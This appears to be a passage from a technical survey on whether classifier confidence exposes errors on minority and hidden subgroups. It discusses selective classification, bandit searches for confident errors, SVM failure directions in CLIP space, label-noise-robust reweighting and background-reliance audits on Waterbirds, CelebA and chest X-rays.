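In a two-class task, a classifier's confidence in its prediction is always at least 50%, so a group with 40% accuracy has an average confidence at least 10 points too high. Ranking the predictions by confidence could still reveal the errors. If the classifier made them with 60% confidence and had higher confidence in almost all its other predictions, they would be at the bottom of the ranking.

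### How confident are the errors on minority groups?

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied classifiers that answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold and leave the rest to a person. They describe each prediction by a margin, which is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. Its size is

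$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the predicted label. At $p = 0.5$ the margin is 0, and at $p = 0.88$ its size is 1.

To see how a threshold can backfire, suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is −0.25 in the minority and 1.5 in the majority. The table shows accuracy on the predictions the classifier keeps.

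| Lowest probability it accepts | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (answers everything) | 40% | 93% |
| 0.88 | 32% | 99% |
| 0.98 | 23% | 99.9% |

In the minority group, the classifier is wrong more often when it is more confident. Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric distributions of this general shape, raising the confidence threshold steadily increases a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and steadily decreases it if it starts below 50%.

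With real classifiers, the effect of raising the confidence threshold varied by dataset. Worst-group accuracy fell on CelebA, and it sometimes rose and sometimes fell on Waterbirds, CivilComments and a set of chest X-rays. On MultiNLI it rose, but slowly. When the model answered only the half of the examples it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second worst.

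Jones and colleagues also found that the worst group would have done better if the classifier had kept the same number of right and wrong answers at each confidence threshold but spread them over the groups at random. Results were similar when they estimated confidence with dropout. On models trained with group DRO, however, a threshold improved accuracy for every group, so confidence was more useful once the groups had similar accuracy.

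A classifier can assign extremely high confidence to its errors on Waterbirds. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) reports 39% accuracy and an average logarithmic loss of 7.7 for waterbirds on land, whereas guessing at 50% would give an average loss of only 0.69. If the correct predictions add almost nothing to the reported average, the wrong ones have an average loss of about 12.7, which corresponds to a probability of three in a million for the true label. A few extreme images may account for much of this loss. The usual correction, dividing all scores by a constant, makes the probabilities less extreme, but with two classes it leaves the order of the predictions unchanged.

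However, confidence does detect many failures on this dataset. *DECIDER* (2024) reports that entropy, which ranks two-class predictions the same way confidence does, detected 49% of a Waterbirds classifier's failures. *DECIDER*'s own method, which uses an image-text model and a language model's knowledge to build a second, less biased model, detected 61%. On CelebA, this method detected 54% of the failures while accepting 97% of the correct predictions.

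Strong shortcuts also make it harder to estimate a model's overall accuracy without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current estimation methods, some of which use confidence, fail on datasets whose groups come from a strong spurious correlation. With images divided by class alone, the methods no longer failed, and their estimates had average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 with true performance.

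Another signal that needs no labels is how much a prediction changes when the image is slightly altered. *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) sorts chest X-rays into four groups by this measure. In the most sensitive group, the share of diseased cases the model caught was 25 to 30 percentage points lower than in more stable groups, yet its average confidence was the highest of the four. Most of that extra confidence was on healthy patients. On diseased patients, the model was about as confident as in the other groups, so ranking them by confidence would have given little warning of the missed cases, but it would not have made them seem safer than diseased patients in other groups.

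### Searching among the confident predictions

In 2016, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, proposed a search that starts where a confidence ranking stops. They call confident errors "unknown unknowns", because nothing in the model's output gives them away. Their method treats the classifier as a black box and works in two steps:

1. Take the inputs that the classifier assigned to one important class with a confidence above 65%, and divide them into partitions with similar features and similar confidence. Each partition has a short description, such as a combination of image parts.
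2. Ask a person for the true label of one input at a time, choosing partitions that have produced many errors or that nobody has yet examined much.

The second step is a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. In a simplified form, it picks the partition $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{u}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log N}{N_i}},$$

where $\bar{u}_i$ is the share of errors found there so far, $N_i$ the number of labels requested there and $N$ the total number. Suppose that after 20 labels, one partition has had six errors in ten tries and another none in two. Their values are 0.6 + 0.77 = 1.37 and 0 + 1.73 = 1.73, so the search tries the second partition again, because two labels say little about it. The full method also subtracts a labelling cost and gives less weight to old results as a partition runs out of inputs.

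Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on photographs of cats and dogs. All the dogs in the training data were black and none of the cats were, so the classifier learned to use colour and misclassified pale dogs as cats with high confidence. The search soon concentrated on partitions of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and mostly avoided white cats. With labels for 20% of the confident predictions, it did better than checking these predictions at random, checking the least confident of them, or checking the images least similar to the training data.

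The method assumes that confident errors occur together and that the available features can distinguish them. If errors are spread evenly over the partitions, the bandit can't do better than choosing at random. Slice discovery makes the same two assumptions, but it starts with a labelled dataset, whereas this method selects which examples to label as it runs.

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that many "unknown unknowns" are errors we should expect. If a well-calibrated classifier is 65% confident, it is wrong 35% of the time, and finding those errors teaches us nothing new about it. They therefore compare the number of errors in a checked set $Q$ with the number that the confidences predict:

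$$\text{discovery ratio} = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_{x \in Q} (1 - c_x)},$$

where $c_x$ is the classifier's confidence. In the example with 100 reviews, the least confident inputs might have an average confidence of 81%. We would then expect 19 errors, and finding 19 gives a ratio of 1. If the inputs in the discovered group have an average confidence of 95%, we would expect five errors, and finding 25 gives a ratio of 5. The second set shows that the confidences are badly wrong for some kind of input, while the first only confirms them.

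Maurer and Bennette also propose their own search, which rewards an error made at confidence $c_x$ by $\log(1/(1-c_x))$, so an error at 99% confidence counts 4.4 times as much as one at 65%. The search also favours errors spread over the data. After each label, it refits a simple model that predicts where the next error is likely to be.

They tested it on four datasets, drawing 1,000 inputs at a time and allowing 100 labels. Two text classifiers were most overconfident on predictions just above the 65% threshold. For these two, checking the least confident predictions first worked about as well as any of the more elaborate searches. The other two classifiers, for book reviews and for cats and dogs, were most overconfident on predictions far above the threshold, and the new search usually had a higher discovery ratio. On cats and dogs, its median ratio was 1.6 times that of checking the least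 confident predictions.

The bandit search of Lakkaraju and colleagues did no better there than checking the least confident predictions, although it clearly did better in their own test. The two tests used different classifiers, different versions of the biased data and different measures of success. Nobody can know beforehand at which confidence levels a new classifier is most overconfident, so it seems sensible to use a few of the available labels to check confident predictions before relying on the confidence ranking.

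### Learning the direction of failure

The most direct comparison between discovered groups and confidence comes from Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*. Their method trains a second, very simple classifier to predict the first one's mistakes. It takes held-out images of one class, computes their CLIP embeddings $x_i$, and sets $c_i = 1$ for images that the original classifier got right and $c_i = -1$ for those it got wrong. A linear support vector machine (SVM) then looks for a flat boundary between the two sets by solving

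$$\min_{w, b} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - c_i (w^\top x_i + b)\big),$$

where $C$ determines how much it tries to avoid errors. The vector $w$ points from the mistakes towards the correct predictions. The method flags an image if $w^\top x + b$ is negative, and ranks images by this value.

A flat boundary can express only a simple pattern. An image misclassified because of a bad label or a strange pose probably won't fit that pattern, so it tends to have little influence on the SVM. CLIP also lets the method describe the direction in words. The method subtracts the embedding of a general caption, such as "a photo of a person", from that of a more specific one, and picks the specific caption whose difference the SVM places furthest on the side of the mistakes.

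Jain and colleagues tested this on a classifier that labels CelebA faces as old or young. They chose training images with four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. The classifier was right on about 91% of the images of old men and young women, and 55% of the images of old women and young men. The latter two groups made up 33% of the test data but 89% of the images that the SVMs flagged.

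This is an enrichment of 2.7 out of a possible 3. We estimate from the accuracies that the two hard groups account for about 71% of the classifier's actual errors. The flagged set therefore shows the groups more clearly than a complete list of errors would.

The SVMs also picked out the hard groups more consistently than the classifier's own confidence, confidence after ten of 30 epochs, the biased network from Learning from Failure, or Domino. (Domino had to work with two slices here, although it normally fits 25.)

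However, this comparison measures how many flagged images belong to the hard groups, not how many are misclassified. The classifier gets more than half of the images in the hard groups right. If the flagged images are typical of their groups, about 41% are misclassified, compared with 21% of all images. A list of the least confident predictions could contain just as many errors without showing any pattern, so the SVMs' clear advantage is that they show what the errors have in common.

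The SVMs also benefited from balanced validation data, with 1,795 faces from each of the four combinations of age and gender. Building such a set requires knowing that gender matters. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test with validation data as skewed as the training data, with 810 faces from each hard group and 3,240 from each easy one. The SVMs still found the hard groups better than confidence did, and the same was true on the original CelebA data without any selection. These results are more relevant to a search for an unknown group.

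The choice of features matters even more. When Jain and colleagues trained the SVMs on the classifier's own penultimate-layer features, the ranking closely followed confidence, as expected, since the final layer computes confidence from the same features. Features from Inception, a network trained on everyday photographs, worked almost as well as CLIP's. The new information therefore came from using an outside network, and CLIP's text component mainly helped with naming the groups.

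This method would be harder to use on new, unlabelled images than the test suggests, because each SVM covers a single true class. If the classifier calls an old woman young, her image should go to the SVM for old faces, which has learned that women are the difficult group. But if we have only the prediction, we would send the image to the SVM for young faces, which has learned that women are easy. The method then fails on the images that the classifier gets wrong.

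### Rare subclasses and X-ray positions

The SVMs' advantage over confidence extends beyond shortcuts to rare subclasses. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses. From each class, Jain and colleagues removed 75% of the training images of the subclass on which a first model performed worst, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals. The SVMs placed the rare subclass at the top of the ranking more consistently than confidence did. They also selected its name as the best description of the failures in 80% of the classes, compared with 20% expected from random guessing among the five names.

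They then used each ranking to choose extra training images from a separate pool. Images chosen by SVM improved accuracy on the rare subclasses more than images chosen by confidence or at random. The images in this pool have labels, so the problem with the true class doesn't arise.

Jain and colleagues applied the SVM to chest X-rays in which nobody had planted a failure. Among patients without fluid around the lungs, the images it flagged were blurrier and darker. Many were anteroposterior X-rays, which technicians often take when a patient is too ill to stand.

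| X-rays without fluid | Share that are anteroposterior |
|---|---|
| All | 38% |
| Misclassified by the model | 55% |
| Flagged by the SVM | 60% |

The least confident predictions didn't show this pattern as clearly. But the enrichment was only about 1.6, and the SVM flagged 28% of the images although the model got just 13% wrong. A radiologist could learn from the SVM that the patient's position affects the model, but would have to look through many correct predictions to find the errors.

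A single direction per class also can't separate several unrelated failures. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that Domino's clusters can.

### When a high loss means a wrong label

Loss not only requires labels, but those labels may be wrong. *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) shows that uncertainty can be a better guide than loss to the minority group when labels are wrong.

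Suppose that 20% of the Waterbirds training labels are wrong and a first model relies only on the background. Its error set contains 192 correctly labelled minority images and 911 mislabelled majority images, so only 17% of the set is useful. If JTT repeats each of these images 100 times, the new training set contains 91,100 copies of mislabelled majority images and only 3,644 correctly labelled majority images, so the final model will learn to give the wrong answer.

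This seems to have happened when Oh and colleagues tried it. With 20% of the labels wrong, JTT's average accuracy was 13.5%, much worse than guessing. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of their own method, END (entropy-based debiasing).

| Wrong labels | Waterbirds, JTT | Waterbirds, END | CelebA, JTT | CelebA, END |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 84.6% | 82.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
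| 10% | 56.5% | 84.2% | 74.8% | 79.7% |
| 20% | 6.0% | 83.2% | 24.5% | 81.1% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 81.8% | 15.1% | 77.8% |

END repeats the examples its first model is most uncertain about, whatever their labels. Oh and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear problem, that these examples mostly lack the shortcut and are mislabeled no more often than the data as a whole. High-loss examples are mislabeled more often.

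An ordinary network's confidence would not work here, because the network may be confident about minority examples and may memorise the wrong labels. END therefore trains the first model with a loss proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the given label. This is the generalised loss from Learning from Failure with $q = 1$, and examples that contradict the model have little influence on its training. END also penalises overconfident predictions and averages several versions of the network. With 30% wrong labels on Waterbirds, up to 30% of the examples END selected came from the minority groups, which make up 5% of the data.

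END trains a model to be uncertain about the minority, which makes the model's uncertainty informative. END shows little about whether an existing classifier's confidence would reveal its failures.

The problem also occurs when label errors arise naturally. Oh and colleagues predicted how strongly drugs bind to proteins, using laboratory measurements that vary between experiments. On one dataset, repeating the examples with the largest errors raised the worst group's squared error from 0.86 to 1.20, while END lowered it to 0.79.

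### Assigning new images to subgroups

Once a classifier is in use, true labels may arrive late or never. The version of Domino in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* uses a mixture model that works without true labels, so a hospital can fit the model on validation images and then assign each new image to one of 15 subgroups. The hospital still needs labels to measure accuracy in each subgroup.

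The test with artificial marks shows that these methods can find hidden groups. The researchers added two marks to chest X-rays, each correlated with an enlarged heart, and treated one of them as unknown. Dividing the images by the known mark missed most of the difference in accuracy. The discovered subgroups that best matched the hidden groups also had about the same accuracy as those groups.

On real X-rays, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* found subgroups with an accuracy below 60%, while most subgroups were at about 90%. Dividing the patients by 20 recorded attributes, including age and sex, revealed no group with accuracy that low. On photographs of skin lesions, one subgroup of 738 images had an accuracy of 5%.

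That figure is partly explained by how few of the lesions were malignant. Only 17 of the 738 were, so a classifier that called all of them malignant would be 2% accurate. The subgroup probably consists largely of false alarms for a rare disease. The mixture can group these together because it gives heavy weight to the predicted probabilities. The false alarms may still share a visible cause, but the accuracy alone doesn't show that.

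For the same reason, we can't tell how much information these subgroups add to confidence scores. A subgroup with 60% accuracy might simply contain the images on which the classifier's probabilities were close to 50%. The researchers compared their subgroups with recorded attributes, not with a ranking of images by confidence. A hospital could check whether the classifier's accuracy on a subgroup is well below its average confidence there.

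### Accurate now, but dependent on the background

Failures that haven't happened yet are hard to find from confidence, loss or error sets. If a classifier recognises waterbirds by the water, it classifies every waterbird on water correctly, and the problem appears only when the background changes. Mansouri proposes an audit that searches for groups like this among correct predictions.

The audit gives each image two scores, $z$ for how strongly the classifier favours one kind of bird and $b$ for how much the background looks like water instead of land. It then searches for a slice in which

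$$F = \min_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(1-p)\,(z - ab)^2\,\big]$$

is small, where $p$ is the classifier's probability for one of the two classes. If $z$ is nearly a multiple of $b$, the classifier's score contains little that the background doesn't already explain, and $F$ is close to zero.

But $F$ is also small when the classifier is simply confident, because the factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.21 at $p = 0.7$ to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. To find out what the search relies on, Mansouri replaced CLIP's water-minus-land direction with a random one. The table compares the results for both directions with slices of similar size made up of random or high-loss images.

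| Selection | Average loss | $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Search with the background direction | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Search with a random direction | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| Random images | 1.03 | 0.013 |
| High-loss images | 5.78 | 0.019 |

The classifier was 98.8% accurate on the audit's slice, which shared almost no images with the high-loss slice (a Jaccard score of 0.001), so a search for errors would never have found it. But a random direction worked about as well as the background direction, so the audit may just have collected confident predictions. About 97% of the slice was landbirds on land, the easiest group in the dataset. Mansouri did not test whether these images are unusually sensitive to a change of background, and acknowledges that the results don't separate confidence from reliance on the background.

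A second experiment did change the backgrounds, but it used the four known groups. Mansouri cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background of either the same type or the opposite type. For waterbirds originally on water, accuracy was 93.2% on new water backgrounds and 40.6% on land backgrounds.

The classifier's more confident predictions failed less often when the background changed from water to land, but many still failed. Among waterbirds it had recognised on water, it misclassified 42% of the more confident half on land, compared with about 71% of the less confident half. Moving the more confident half to a different water background changed fewer than 1% of the predictions.

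Mansouri then tried to predict which of these birds the classifier would get wrong on land, using only the original pictures and their labels. Adding two measures of the background to the classifier's confidence, loss and scores improved average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts failures first, by 0.026. The gain was small but occurred in all five training runs. The method also required a background score learned from labelled backgrounds, so someone had to suspect the background beforehand.
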